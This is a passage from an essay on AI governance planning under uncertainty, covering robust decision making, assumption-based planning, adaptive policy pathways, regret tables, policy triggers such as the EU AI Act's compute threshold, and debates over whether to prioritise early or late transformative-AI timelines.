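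Several exercises suggest that monitoring matters. The plan for 2040 cannot work without it. In Intelligence Rising, the facilitator can make it harder to break a treaty secretly if players have put more effort into verification, though players often break treaties anyway. In GO-Science's Augmented Growth scenario, allied countries agree on safety standards, but confirming that anyone is obeying them remains difficult. People who work on AI risk read one another's work and share many assumptions, so these three findings are not independent, but they do show that the need for monitoring arises in more than one storyline.

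The exercises also suggest two cases in which the equipment would be useless. Under Slow Burn, AI might stay too weak for anyone to want a treaty about it. If chips and algorithms improved until a university's computers could train dangerous AI, there would be too many machines to inspect. So the equipment would help only if AI became dangerous while training it still required large data centres, and no scenario or game gives the probability of that. Games also can't show that the equipment would be hard to cheat, because the facilitator decides how well it works. A trial at a real data centre, with a team paid to hide what its chips were doing, would be a much better test.

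## Choosing actions that hold up across many futures

A government has to decide whether to pay for equipment to monitor large data centres before it knows whether dangerous AI will still need such centres. The equipment takes one to two years to get ready, so a government that waits to find out may act too late. People who plan reservoirs, sea walls and armies often face the same problem, and since about 1990 they have developed several methods for it. Planners using these methods start with a plan and look for the futures in which it would fail, instead of following the usual practice of agreeing on a forecast and then looking for the plan that suits it best.

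### Running a plan through hundreds of futures

Robert Lempert and his colleagues at RAND call their method robust decision making. A robust plan does well compared with the alternatives over a wide range of futures, though another plan may do better in any single future. Planners first list the actions they could take, the uncertainties they can't control, the models that connect actions with results, and the measures by which they will judge success. A computer calculates how each plan would perform under hundreds or thousands of combinations of assumptions, and analysts look for conditions that the failures share. The planners then change the plan to deal with those conditions and test it again.

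*Making Good Decisions Without Predictions* (Lempert, Popper and colleagues, 2013) describes how this worked for a water agency in southern California. In 2005 the agency planned to meet growing demand by using 75% more groundwater and 600% more recycled water, but the plan ignored climate change. Two years later RAND tested the plan against 200 futures up to 2030. In nearly 120 of them, the total cost, including the cost of water shortages, was at least 20% above the original estimate, which the agency counted as failure.

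The analysts varied six uncertain quantities, and three of them explained the failures. The plan became too expensive only when rainfall fell by at least 10%, the amount of rain soaking into the ground fell by at least 3%, and climate change affected imported water more severely than expected, all at the same time. Knowing which combination to watch for was far more useful to the agency than an average rainfall forecast.

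RAND then tested an adaptive version of the plan. The agency would take the same first steps, but every five years it would compare projected supply with projected demand and act if the gap had grown too large. This cut the number of failures to about 30. The agency chose this version but added more recycling and more storage of water from wet years, which cut failures to 25. The regular checks prevented about 90 failures, and the extra early work prevented about five more. These results depend on the agency acting when the gap appears, which an agency short of money might not do.

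The analysts chose the 200 futures to cover a range of assumptions, and nobody established that all were equally likely, so a plan that fails in 120 of them does not necessarily have a 60% chance of failing. Including more dry futures would have raised the number of failures, even though the actual chance of drought would have been the same.

RAND's second example is a political dispute over federal support for terrorism insurance. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, American insurers stopped covering commercial buildings against terrorism, so in 2002 Congress promised to compensate insurers for very large losses. When the law came up for renewal in 2007, the Congressional Budget Office and the Treasury estimated that it would cost taxpayers money. RAND varied 17 assumptions over thousands of runs and found that two mattered most. One was the likelihood of an attack causing more than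 $40 billion of damage, about twice the losses of 2001. The other was how much Congress would pay uninsured owners.

Both official estimates had assumed that Congress would pay those owners nothing. Under almost any other assumption, the law saved taxpayers money, because more owners would have insurance and fewer would need government help. Congress renewed the law. RAND is not a neutral judge of its own influence on that vote, but its analysis did move the debate from a number nobody could know to a question people could discuss sensibly, which was whether Congress would really leave the owners of a ruined district with nothing.

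For AI, analysts could similarly ask what someone would have to believe to reject the monitoring equipment. The difficulty is with the models, the third of the four lists. Engineers can check a model of a river basin against past droughts, but nobody has a tested model of how a treaty would change what AI companies and governments do. Analysts can run several rival models, though all of them may leave out the same thing. RAND says it uses the method for water, energy and coastal resilience, and in all three at least part of the model is physics. Lempert (2025), in *Supporting Climate-Related Decisions Under Uncertainty*, presents the method as one for climate policy, where he thinks the search for predictions can be counterproductive and sometimes dangerous.

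Lempert also wrote about AI in a collection that Parson and colleagues introduced in 2019. He described one scenario in which the widespread use of AI restricts people's ability to direct their own lives and another in which it strengthens that ability, and speculated about which algorithm designs might push the world towards each. This is a thoughtful use of scenarios, but it is far from a plan that anyone could test against 200 futures.

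### Finding the assumptions a plan rests on

Assumption-based planning needs no computer model, so it is easier to use on AI. A RAND team led by James Dewar developed it for the US Army, which was trying to plan up to 30 years ahead. The Soviet Union, the enemy the Army had planned around, was beginning to collapse, so extrapolating from current trends had become nearly useless. In *Assumption-Based Planning*, Dewar, Builder and colleagues (1993) proposed starting instead from the assumptions behind the existing plan, which the planners could know.

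The first step is to list those assumptions and pick out the important ones, meaning those that would force major changes in the plan if they turned out false. The second is to find which of these a plausible event could break during the plan's period. For each one, planners then define signposts, shaping actions and hedging actions. A signpost is an event or threshold that clearly indicates that the assumption is becoming more or less vulnerable. A shaping action is something the organisation does now to control whether the assumption holds. A hedging action prepares the organisation for the assumption's failure.

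In a later book, also titled *Assumption-Based Planning*, Dewar explains these terms with a plan for a romantic dinner on a restaurant patio. A forecast of rain that morning is a signpost. Taking an unreliable car to the garage beforehand is a shaping action, because it makes a breakdown less likely. Asking a neighbour whether you could borrow their car is a hedging action, because it gives you another way to get to dinner if yours breaks down.

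The most dangerous assumptions are often ones that nobody has written down. In 2000 Dewar's team noticed that all of a manufacturer's plans seemed to assume that the economic boom would continue. The head of planning was taken aback, but agreed that the company should think about a downturn. The market fell before the company had finished doing so. Finding the assumption made the fall less of a surprise, but the company had too little time to prepare properly.

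The table applies the method to the plan for the United States and China to monitor each other's data centres. The entries are examples, and a real list would be much longer.

| Assumption | Signpost | Shaping action | Hedging action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training dangerous AI takes a large data centre | A small laboratory matches the best model of two years earlier | Keep the most efficient training methods secret | Prepare defences against AI that anyone can train |
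| Each country can find the other's chips | Known chips fall well short of known sales | Make manufacturers record who buys each chip | Develop other ways to spot a hidden data centre, such as its power use |
| Both governments want the agreement to last | One of them delays an inspection | Give both countries a share in the benefits of joint research | Keep a national research programme ready to restart |

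The method helps to expose a conflict in the last row. A research programme on standby protects a country if the agreement collapses, but the other country may take it as a sign that the first expects to cheat. The hedging action would then help to cause the collapse it was meant to insure against. Planners might prefer a weaker hedge that inspectors could see.

There is little hard evidence that the method works. Dewar and colleagues admit that nothing done in the short term can prove a planning method's value, and that watching one plan over many years can't either unless somebody runs a competing plan alongside it. They judge the method by whether planners find it useful, and the Army did. People can find a method useful because it makes them feel prepared, but the logic of this one is simple enough that a planner can judge each result directly, for example by checking whether the plan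 did depend on the economic boom.

### Planning what comes next

Listing signposts and hedging actions does not settle the order in which an organisation should act over several decades. Marjolijn Haasnoot and her colleagues worked on this problem for the Rhine delta in the Netherlands, where a dyke or canal can last a century and nobody knows how fast the climate will change. In *Dynamic adaptive policy pathways*, Haasnoot, Kwakkel and colleagues (2013) assume that every policy will eventually stop working. They call the conditions under which a policy no longer meets its objectives an adaptation tipping point, and the time when those conditions arrive its sell-by date.

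A policy's sell-by date depends on which future comes about, so planners estimate a range. A flood barrier might last 40 to 60 years, with an average of 50. The range only has to be roughly right, because planners use it to estimate when they will need the next policy. They then draw all the workable sequences of policies as a map like that of an underground railway. Each line is a policy, a terminus marks its tipping point, and interchange stations show which policies can follow.

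In a hypothetical example from Haasnoot and colleagues, the current policy starts missing its targets after four years, and planners can replace it with action A, B, C or D. A and D work for the rest of the century in every scenario, and C does in all but one. B lasts only about five years before planners have to switch again. If A and D are expensive, choosing C is a reasonable gamble, provided that planners can still switch later. Building houses on the land that D would need might save money today but rule out switching to D.

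London's flood defences are a real example. The Thames Barrier has protected the city since the early 1980s, and in 2012 the Environment Agency published Thames Estuary 2100, a plan for what should follow it. According to Haasnoot and colleagues, the project used decision trees to plan a series of decisions about rising sea levels. The agency can keep raising walls and improving the existing barrier if the sea rises slowly, but London may need a new barrier if it rises fast. The agency keeps measuring the sea level and other conditions, protects land it may need, and expects to choose a replacement or an upgrade by about 2040. Choosing now would mean spending money based on a guess about the climate of 2100, but if the agency waited until the barrier was failing, it would have no time to build.

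Data-centre monitoring can also stop working after some years. Suppose, with invented numbers, that monitoring starts in 2028 and inspectors can find any site at least a thousandth of the size that dangerous AI then requires. If better algorithms halve the required size each year, monitoring works for about ten years. If they cut it to a third each year, monitoring works for a little over six years, and if they cut it to a tenth, for only three. The two governments would therefore need a successor policy some time between 2031 and 2038.

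If that successor were a system of controls at chip factories that took four years to negotiate, negotiations would have to begin in 2027 to be safe, a year before the first inspection. A government that regarded monitoring as the solution would probably not start on the next policy until monitoring had begun to fail. The main advantage of drawing the map is that it shows how early work on a successor has to start.

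### A table of regrets

Comparing plans across futures requires a measure of how badly each one can go wrong. One common measure is regret, which is how much less a plan achieves in a given future than the best available plan would have. In the illustrative table below, the fast measures might be emergency plans and better security at AI companies, and slow institution-building might mean setting up a new international regulator. The mixture divides effort between them. The columns show when transformative AI arrives. Each cell gives the plan's value on an invented scale, followed by its regret in brackets.

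| Plan | Before 2030 | 2030 to 2036 | Later | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast measures | 8 (0) | 5 (0) | 2 (8) | 8 |
| Slow institution-building | 0 (8) | 4 (1) | 10 (0) | 8 |
| Mixture | 6 (2) | 5 (0) | 6 (4) | 4 |

Someone who wants to keep the largest possible regret small should choose the mixture. Although it never beats both of the other plans at once, it is at most 4 points worse than the better one. This choice requires no probabilities, which is attractive when nobody can agree on them.

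A planner willing to give probabilities can instead calculate each plan's expected value by multiplying its worth in each period by the chance of arrival in that period, then adding the results.

| Plan | Expected value with chances of 20%, 30% and 50% | Expected value with chances of 30%, 30% and 40% |
|---|---|---|
| Fast measures | 4.1 | 4.7 |
| Slow institution-building | 6.2 | 5.2 |
| Mixture | 5.7 | 5.7 |

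Moving ten percentage points of probability from late arrival to early arrival changes the best plan from slow work to the mixture, and few forecasters would claim that their estimates are accurate to within ten points.

Ord considers choosing a plan to minimise regret a common mistake in thinking about AI timelines. People avoid long projects because they imagine how foolish they would feel if AI made years of their work obsolete, but that feeling would not show that the decision was wrong. In his Forethought essay, he gives the example of writing a book, which he thinks needs about five years to have much effect. He sees a one-in-five chance that transformative AI comes first, in which case he would regret writing it, but the book keeps about 80% of the expected value it would otherwise have. If he aims to do as much good as possible, he should compare that expected value with that of his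 other options and ignore the potential embarrassment.

The regret in the table is a difference between two results, not an emotion. But Ord's point still applies to the rule, because the rule gives a future with a 1% chance as much weight as one with a 90% chance. Someone nearly certain that AI would arrive late would give up almost 4 points by choosing the mixture, just to limit the damage in a future they thought very unlikely.

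The best reply to Ord is that people who have to act together do not agree on the probabilities. Whatever probabilities are used, the mixture's expected value is at most 4 points below that of the best plan, because its average regret across the three periods cannot exceed its largest regret. Each of the other two plans can fall 8 points short. A committee that cannot agree on a timeline can therefore adopt the mixture knowing that no member will think it a terrible mistake. This is a good reason for a government or a coalition to care about regret, but a much weaker one for an individual who has thought about the evidence and formed a view.

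The table can also be used to work backwards from each plan to the beliefs that would make it the best choice, as RAND did with the insurance law. With these values, slow work is best if the chance of late arrival exceeds the chance of early arrival by more than 20 percentage points. Fast measures are best if early arrival is more than twice as likely as late arrival. Between those limits, the mixture is best.

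Ord's forecast gives a 10% to 20% chance before 2030 and about 55% after 2036, which favours slow work. Kokotajlo's forecast, as it stood in Ord's essay, gives less than a 50% chance before 2030 and about 24% after 2036, which favours the mixture unless the chance before 2030 is above 48%. Someone whose forecast is at the top of the AI Futures Project's latest range, a 65% chance before 2028, would almost certainly choose fast measures. The choice therefore depends on which forecast a planner uses, even if the uncertainty is deep.

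The values are as open to doubt as the probabilities. If slow work were worth 7 instead of 10 in a late-arrival future, perhaps because later governments changed the institution's purpose, its expected value with chances of 20%, 30% and 50% would fall from 6.2 to 4.7, below that of the mixture. Forecasters publish their probabilities and debate them at length, but hardly anybody publishes an estimate of what an institution founded in 2027 would be worth in 2040.

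A stranger weakness of minimising the largest regret is that adding an option nobody wants can change the choice. Suppose somebody proposes a gamble worth minus 15 if AI arrives before 2030, 0 if it arrives from 2030 to 2036, and 17 if it arrives later. It would not be the best choice under either set of probabilities. But it raises the best possible result in the late column to 17, so the mixture's largest regret becomes 11 while that of slow work stays at 8. The rule now selects slow work over the mixture, though the results of both are unchanged. Anyone who uses the rule should therefore settle which options are serious before calculating, and be wary when a colleague adds one late.

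### Review dates and triggers in AI policy

Plans that adapt to events can do better than any fixed plan in the table. Haasnoot and colleagues distinguish signposts, the information planners track, from triggers, the values at which they have committed to act. When a trigger is reached, planners may defend the plan without changing it, correct it, take advantage of an opportunity, or start again because the original analysis no longer holds. They choose among these responses in advance, while there is still time to debate them.

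Some AI rules already work roughly this way. The simplest is the review clause, which sets a date for reviewing a law. As adopted in 2024, the EU's AI Act required the European Commission to check its lists of banned practices and high-risk uses every year and to evaluate the whole law every four years. If the length of tasks that AI can complete doubles every 7 months, it grows about 3-fold between annual reviews and more than 100-fold between four-yearly ones. If it doubles every 4 months, the figures are 8-fold and about 4,000-fold. A four-year cycle would suit a water agency, but at either of these rates each evaluation of the AI Act would concern a largely different technology.

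The same law sets a trigger by presuming that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if training it took more than 10²⁵ calculations, a number the Commission can change. Companies can count calculations before a model exists, which makes this an early and fairly clear signpost. But the threshold will go out of date as algorithms improve. If the calculations needed for a given ability fell to a third each year, a model with the same abilities as one at the threshold would need only 1/81 as many after four years, far below the threshold.

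Triggers based on measured abilities avoid this problem because they depend on what a model can do, regardless of the resources used to train it. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in 2023, was an early example, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar frameworks. Each commits the company to stronger safeguards once its models reach certain abilities, such as giving real help to someone trying to make a biological weapon.

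Anthropic's experience also shows how unclear such a trigger can be. In May 2025 it applied stricter safeguards to its model Claude Opus 4 because it could no longer rule out that the model had crossed the threshold for helping with such weapons, although it had not concluded that the model had done so. This was sensible, because the tests were uncertain and the possible harm was enormous. But being unable to rule something out is a much looser trigger than a number, and it leaves the decision with the company's own staff. A company can also rewrite a voluntary policy when a trigger becomes inconvenient, whereas changing a law at least requires a public vote.

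### How much warning a signpost gives

Shell provides perhaps the best example of a signpost that worked. Dewar and colleagues take the story from Peter Schwartz, who worked on Shell's scenarios. In the early 1980s Shell was considering a huge platform in a North Sea gas field, which would be profitable only if gas stayed expensive. European countries had informally agreed to buy no more than 35% of their gas from the Soviet Union, but they might drop the limit and let in cheap Soviet gas if relations with Moscow improved. Shell's planners worked out who might lead a more open Soviet Union, and their list included Mikhail Gorbachev and the economist Abel Aganbegyan. In 1985 Gorbachev brought Aganbegyan to Moscow as his chief economic adviser, which gave Shell its warning several years before the Soviet Union collapsed.

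The story is a little too neat, since people remember the names that proved right and forget the rest of the list. Even so, Aganbegyan's appointment meets the two requirements that Dewar and colleagues set for a signpost. It was unambiguous enough to act on, and it was genuine, because it was not made to mislead an oil company.

Signposts for AI have trouble with both requirements, mainly because they have to come so early. A signpost is useful only if the time between seeing it and the event is longer than the time needed to respond. Suppose that AI becomes dangerous when it can complete tasks that take a person a working year, or 2,000 hours, an arbitrary threshold chosen for illustration. The table shows how short the tasks AI can complete must still be when the signpost appears, if there is to be enough time to respond.

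| Time needed to respond | Task length at the signpost if it doubles every 7 months | Task length at the signpost if it doubles every 4 months |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 1,100 hours | 700 hours |
| 1 year | 610 hours | 250 hours |
| 2 years | 190 hours | 31 hours |
| 5 years | 5 hours | 4 minutes |

If growth is fast, a response that takes two years needs a signpost at a time horizon of 31 hours. METR's estimate for one model early in 2026 had a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours, so it was unclear whether that model had passed the signpost. A response that takes five years would have needed a signpost at four minutes, which AI passed some time ago without causing much alarm. An early signpost gives enough time to act but little reason to believe that action is necessary, a difficulty Collingridge described for technology in general.

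The second requirement, that a signpost be genuine, is harder to meet when the people who report a result could lose money because of it. A company that must stop selling a model if it passes a threshold has a reason to test it less rigorously. Outsiders also see only part of the evidence. Anthropic, for example, kept most of the strongest evidence out of METR's published assessment of the company's progress, so a government relying on that assessment would have to trust METR's judgment about material the government could not read. Dewar and colleagues advise planners to decide at the start who will watch each signpost and to check that those people are able to. For AI, this probably means giving a public body the legal right to test models inside the companies.

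Even a good signpost can appear too late. Dewar and colleagues mention the anti-tank weapons of the 1973 Arab-Israeli war, whose effectiveness became clear only once the fighting had started. Military planners usually get some warning, because it takes time to turn a demonstration into a weapon in service. But an AI company can release a new model to millions of people within weeks of finishing it, or use it privately first to speed up its own research, in which case the public signpost appears last. Where surprise is possible, Dewar and colleagues recommend taking hedging actions immediately. Ord argues similarly in the Forethought essay that the uncertainty about timelines is unlikely to be resolved until events are already under way, when only the bluntest responses will remain.

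Whether an action can wait for a signpost depends on how long it takes. Ord compares governments to the authorities of a town beneath a volcano, where experts disagree about whether it will erupt within a year or after ten. The town can keep an evacuation plan ready and use it when the ground starts to shake. But it has to start building earthworks to divert the lava now, because there won't be enough time to build them once the tremors begin. In AI policy, an order to disconnect a data centre can wait for a signpost, like the evacuation, but work on a treaty or a trained inspectorate has to start before one appears.

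This suggests an adaptive plan that starts slow institution-building immediately, keeps fast measures ready, and switches to them if a signpost appears. Suppose that, on the regret table's scale, this plan is worth 6 if AI arrives before 2030 with enough warning, 1 if it arrives before 2030 without enough warning, 5 if it arrives from 2030 to 2036, and 9 if it arrives later. The plan's largest regret is smaller than the mixture's only if the chance of enough warning, given an early arrival, is above 60%. With no chance of warning, its largest regret is 7, only slightly smaller than that of slow work alone.

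The adaptive plan needs a much lower chance of warning if plans are judged by expected value. With chances of 30%, 30% and 40% for the three periods, it beats the mixture if the chance of warning is above 20%. With chances of 20%, 30% and 50%, it beats slow work if there is any chance of warning. A legislature could raise the chance of having enough warning, without better forecasts, by passing the emergency powers in advance. A minister would then only have to confirm that AI had reached the threshold, so six months' warning might be enough where two years would otherwise have been too short.

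## Whether to plan for early or late transformative AI

In the regret table, slow institution-building had a value of 10 if transformative AI arrives after 2036 and 0 if it arrives before 2030. Those numbers were illustrative, but people who work on the risks of AI make a similar judgment whenever they choose a job, a research topic or a grant. They disagree about how much present effort should go to futures where transformative AI is ten or more years away. Even two people with the same AI timeline can disagree, because the answer also depends on how much good their work would do in each future.

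### Probability times leverage

Leverage is the expected impact of a given effort if transformative AI arrives on a particular date. A project's expected value is its leverage for each arrival date times the probability of that date, summed over all dates.

Suppose someone sees a 30% chance that transformative AI arrives around 2030 and a 60% chance that it arrives around 2040. One project would do 3 units of good if AI arrived around 2030 and none if it arrived around 2040. Another would do none in the early case and 1 unit in the late case. The first project's expected value is 0.3 × 3 = 0.9 units and the second's is 0.6 × 1 = 0.6, so the first is better even though late arrival is twice as likely.

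Ord's example of writing a book is a simple case of the same sum, with no leverage if AI arrives within the five years the book needs and full leverage if it arrives later. The book keeps 80% of its value on Ord's forecast and roughly 40% on Kokotajlo's, as it stood in Ord's essay. That is a large loss, but the two values differ by only a factor of two, and Ord observes that it is not uncommon for a person's best option to be several times better than the second best. He guesses that if someone's best option takes five to ten years to pay off, it will still be the best about half the time after allowing for AI.

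Ord takes his examples from his own career. In 2009 he and the philosopher William MacAskill founded Giving What We Can, whose members pledge part of their income to charity, and more than 10,000 people have since joined. He nearly didn't write *The Precipice*, his book on catastrophic risks, because he thought AGI might be too close. Because he chose successful projects of his own, these examples show that slow projects can achieve a great deal but give little evidence of how often that happens.

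On the other side, Ord also acknowledges that fewer people work on AI safety and governance now than probably will later, so each person working now may matter more. He thinks this sometimes outweighs the risk that a slow project comes too late.

### The case for early dates

In the first reply to Ord's essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt agreed that timelines should be broad but argued that most people should still focus on the early part of the range. He gave a 25% chance that AI would fully automate AI research within two and a half years.

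He still gave a 50% chance that transformative AI was more than five years away, so his case for planning for early dates rests mostly on how much good the work can do. Early dates are more neglected. Less will have changed by then, which makes it easier to aim work at the right companies and techniques. He thinks an early transition would be more dangerous, and that most kinds of work do more good where the danger is greater. He also expects people to think better about something close and concrete. He thinks work aimed at early dates usually remains useful if transformative AI comes late, and that work aimed at late dates is less useful if it comes early.

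Another reason to prepare for early dates first is that there will be time to prepare for later ones if AI hasn't arrived. Suppose 500 people work in a field, and AI will arrive at the end of either 2031 or 2041, with equal probability. If all of them plan for 2031, they can put in 2,500 person-years before that date. If AI hasn't arrived by then, they have another ten years, or 5,000 person-years, to prepare for 2041, so the later date would get twice as much work even if nobody thought about it until 2032.

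This assumes that people can do the later work in any order and at any speed. A treaty that takes twelve years to negotiate would not be ready by 2041 if talks began in 2032, however many diplomats took part. The example therefore supports postponing work only if more people could finish it faster.

Greenblatt's claim about danger holds only for some views of the risk. Oscar Delaney's *What timelines to act on* lists two arguments that seem to contradict each other. The "firefighting" argument is that if you think a catastrophe is unlikely overall, most of the danger probably lies in transformative AI arriving unusually early, so you should work on that case. According to the "playing to your outs" argument, you should work on making the most of a late arrival if you think a catastrophe is very likely, because that is probably your best hope.

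Both follow from an S-shaped success curve, which Delaney mentions. On the standard version, a small push raises the chance of success in proportion to *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the prior chance of success. The push does most when *p* is 50% and very little when success is nearly certain or nearly hopeless, so greater danger increases its effect only until the danger reaches 50%. For someone who puts the danger at 30% if AI comes early and 5% if it comes late, a push would do over four times as much in the early case. With estimates of 98% and 80% instead, it would do about eight times as much in the late case.

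### MacAskill and Taylor's three scenarios

Two months before Greenblatt's reply, MacAskill and Mia Taylor published *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (Forethought, 2026), in which they question whether early dates matter more. They call it a rough research note and say they are less confident than usual in its methods. They compare three dates by which AI might fully automate AI research and development.

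| | End of 2027 | End of 2035 | End of 2045 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who gets there first | Very likely one of today's leading American companies | Probably the United States, though perhaps through a new company or a government project | The United States or China, with about equal probability |
| What the world is like | Much like today's, with limited use of AI outside software | AI at today's level has had a decade to spread | AI has been a deep part of the economy for some time |
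| What happens next | Rapid gains, mostly from better software | Slower gains | Probably the slowest gains, with time to put human-level AI to work on safety |

The 2035 scenario ends a year before the ten-to-twenty-year window begins, and the 2045 scenario falls near the end of it. The 2027 scenario is about a year away, so anyone planning for it needs work that produces results almost immediately.

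MacAskill and Taylor distinguish two ways to improve the long-term future. One is to reduce the risk of an AI takeover, in which AI systems seize control from humanity. The other is to improve what happens if there is no takeover, for instance by preventing a small group from using AI to stage a coup. If *p* is the chance of avoiding takeover and *V* is the value of the future without one, raising *p* by Δ*p* gains Δ*p* × *V*, and raising *V* by Δ*V* gains *p* × Δ*V*.

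The value of each kind of work therefore depends on success at the other. Cutting takeover risk by one percentage point is worth twice as much if the future it saves is twice as good. People who compare early and late dates usually consider only how much risk they could remove and leave out *V*.

### What the numbers rest on

To estimate *V*, MacAskill and Taylor assume that almost all of the expected value comes from the chance of a near-best future. They break that chance into four steps, each conditional on no takeover and on the steps above it. Each author gives separate figures, with Taylor's first in every cell.

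| Chance of | 2027 | 2035 | 2045 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoiding a world in which fewer than 20 people control nearly everything | 76% / 80.1% | 80% / 86.5% | 75% / 80.1% |
| Avoiding other catastrophes, such as war or engineered pandemics | 97% / 98.5% | 96% / 97% | 95% / 95.5% |
| Giving power to enough people with good enough values | 57% / 16% | 65% / 19.5% | 55% / 13.7% |
| Avoiding failures of reflection or of bargaining between value systems | 50% / 34.5% | 55% / 41.6% | 40% / 40.1% |
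| All four together | 0.21 / 0.044 | 0.27 / 0.068 | 0.16 / 0.042 |

Taylor's published total for 2045 is 0.14, but her four figures multiply to 0.157. MacAskill's multiply to 0.042 and his published total is 0.043, a difference that rounding could explain. By the published totals, the future is worth 58% to 93% more if transformative AI arrives in 2035 than if it arrives in 2045. Using the multiplied figures instead narrows the range to 62% to 75%. With either method, the future is worth more if arrival is in 2035 than in 2027, by about 30% on Taylor's figures and about 55% on MacAskill's.

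In the first row, for 2027, Taylor gives a 10% chance that China gains a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead large enough to dominate all its rivals, and thinks extreme concentration of power would follow about half the time. She gives the United States an 85% chance of such a lead, with a 22% risk of a coup if it gets one. A Chinese lead therefore adds 5 percentage points of risk and an American lead about 19, which leaves a 76% chance of avoiding extreme concentration of power. By 2045, a Chinese lead adds 25 points and an American lead only about 2.

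According to MacAskill and Taylor, early arrival loses value mainly through power concentration, and late arrival mainly through the influence of authoritarian governments. But the first row accounts for little of the difference in their estimates. With only the first two rows, arrival in 2035 comes out 4% better than arrival in 2027 on Taylor's figures and 6% better on MacAskill's. Most of the advantage comes from the rows on values and reflection, which include further effects of concentrated power and Chinese influence.

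Those two rows also have the least support. Taylor calls her figures for both "illegible guesses", and MacAskill says he is particularly unsure about reflection. If Taylor had put reflection at 65% instead of 50% for 2027, that date would have scored almost the same as 2035. They say they might have ranked 2027 first if they had made the estimates on a different day. They had expected 2045 to do best, because early arrival seemed so chaotic, until they thought through what a Chinese lead would mean.

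I would not change careers over a ranking this fragile, and they don't ask anyone to. Their more lasting contribution is the formula, which shows that a person can't judge leverage from takeover risk alone.

On MacAskill and Taylor's figures, someone should focus on 2027 if they could reduce takeover risk there by at least 1.3 to 1.5 percentage points for every point they could remove in 2035. They think researchers and policymakers who already know the subject well could plausibly do that. They doubt that funders could, because new projects need time to grow before they can use tens of billions of dollars well. A slower transition might also let funders pay for large amounts of AI labour for safety work.

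Growth also affects researchers and funders differently. MacAskill and Taylor estimate that the effective altruism community has grown 10% to 25% a year. If that continued, the community would be about 2 to 6 times as large after eight years, and about 6 to 55 times as large after eighteen. A larger field would probably make late arrival safer, but each member would make less difference. If every doubling of effort does the same amount of good, an extra year of work in a field six times as large does a sixth as much good. Donors can partly offset this by investing, since a fund that grows as fast as the field keeps its share of the total, but researchers can't save their working hours for later.

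For work on improving a future without takeover, MacAskill and Taylor tentatively favour 2045. They think takeover is less likely if AI comes late, because people will know more and the transition will probably be slower, so *p* is higher. One reason for doubt is that current AI gets a good understanding of human values by learning from human writing, and a later kind of AI might lack that understanding. They can't tell whether people could improve the future more or less if AI comes later. Understanding should grow, but the safety community might lose its closeness to the leading companies, especially if governments or China take the lead.

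### When the important decisions come

*Timelines to what?* (Trevor Levin, 2026) argues that people should ask when the most important decisions will happen, instead of when AI will reach some level of ability. Levin reports that Greenblatt, the leading advocate of early dates in this dispute, in conversation assigned 15% of the decisions' total importance to the years before 2029, 25% to 2029 to 2032, 20% to 2033 to 2036 and 40% to the years after 2036. The largest share therefore falls in or beyond the ten-to-twenty-year window. These dates are noticeably later than Greenblatt's forecast of AI's abilities, because people will still have to decide how to use very capable AI after it exists.

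Levin then adjusts for leverage by counting work on decisions before 2029 three times as heavily as work on decisions from 2029 to 2036, and work on later decisions a third as heavily. The last column of the table shows the results if both multipliers are half as strong, at 1.5 and two-thirds.

| Period | Share of decision importance | Levin's multiplier | Share after adjustment | Share with weaker multipliers |
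|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2029 | 15% | 3 | 44% | 24% |
| 2029 to 2032 | 25% | 1 | 24% | 27% |
| 2033 to 2036 | 20% | 1 | 19% | 21% |
| After 2036 | 40% | 1/3 | 13% | 28% |

The years before 2029 matter more than three times as much as the years after 2036 under Levin's multipliers, but slightly less under the weaker ones. Levin took his multipliers from the median answers to a somewhat different question in a 2024 internal survey by Coefficient Giving, the funder formerly called Open Philanthropy. He says they may well be totally wrong.

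He applies them to someone deciding whether to spend 2027 and 2028 on a master's degree that would make them 40% more effective until 2036. Without the degree, they can work on all 60 points of decision importance up to 2036. With it, they miss the first 15 points but are 1.4 times as effective on the other 45, which gives 63, so taking the degree is slightly better. After the adjustment for leverage, skipping it is better, by 87 to 61. Skipping becomes the better choice once the early multiplier exceeds 1.2, far below Levin's 3, so a student who accepts even a weak version of the neglectedness argument should probably skip the degree.

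Delaney reaches a milder conclusion and suggests acting on roughly the 30th percentile of one's timeline, the date by which one thinks transformative AI has a 30% chance of arriving. That date is earlier than the forecaster's own median but can still be many years away. It is about 2029 for Kokotajlo's forecast in Ord's essay, about 2033 for Ord's own, and the mid-2040s for the experts on the LEAP panel, which is well inside the ten-to-twenty-year window.

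### What can be left until later

Another argument for concentrating on early dates is that future AI could do much of the work needed for later ones. Vaintrob and colleagues (2026) observe in *Which questions can't we punt?* that AI strategy has more open questions than people have time to answer. At some point AI will multiply the capacity to answer them. Research done now on questions that don't need answers until after that point could turn out to be worth very little.

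They define the early period as ending a month or two after humanity's capacity for strategic research reaches 100 times today's level. They guess this will take about five years, but perhaps anywhere from 1.5 to 15. For questions about later periods, they would assume the work can wait unless there is a reason to do it now.

They would mostly postpone detailed laws for living alongside superintelligent AI, rules for dividing up galaxies, and the exact terms of bargains with advanced AI systems. They would keep studying which checks and balances will fail as AI spreads through government, dangers that arise before superintelligence, and early choices that will be hard to reverse. Often a single subject includes both kinds of work. A legal scholar might leave the constitution of a superintelligent society for later, but study how courts should handle the AI agents of the next few years.

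One reader replied that this makes timing one factor to weigh among several, rather than a reason to rule questions out. Suppose there is a 75% chance that AI will do 100 times as much work on a question before anyone needs the answer, which would make today's work about 1% as valuable, and a 25% chance that it won't help at all. Today's work then keeps about 26% of its expected value. A late question could still deserve attention if it were more than four times as important or as tractable as the best early one. At a 95% chance, today's work would keep only 6%, so the argument depends heavily on whether anyone can be that sure AI will help.

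Some later problems also need early action, because even clever AI advice can't recover every missed opportunity. The United States and China might each promise to share the benefits of superintelligence while both fear losing the race to it, but once one of them has won, it has much less reason to agree. Officials who take office before the transition may still be in charge during it, and a precedent on autonomous weapons may already have shaped the armies that AI would be advising.

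### Handing unfinished research to AI

In *Short Timelines Don't Devalue Long Horizon Research*, Nesov (2025) argues that slow safety research can be worth doing even if AI that can do research arrives in a few years, because the AI could take over the unfinished work. For example, the mathematical theory of how an ideal agent should reason might take people decades to make practical. A clear partial theory would help people direct the AI. Without one, they would have to rely more on the AI's own judgment about what to study.

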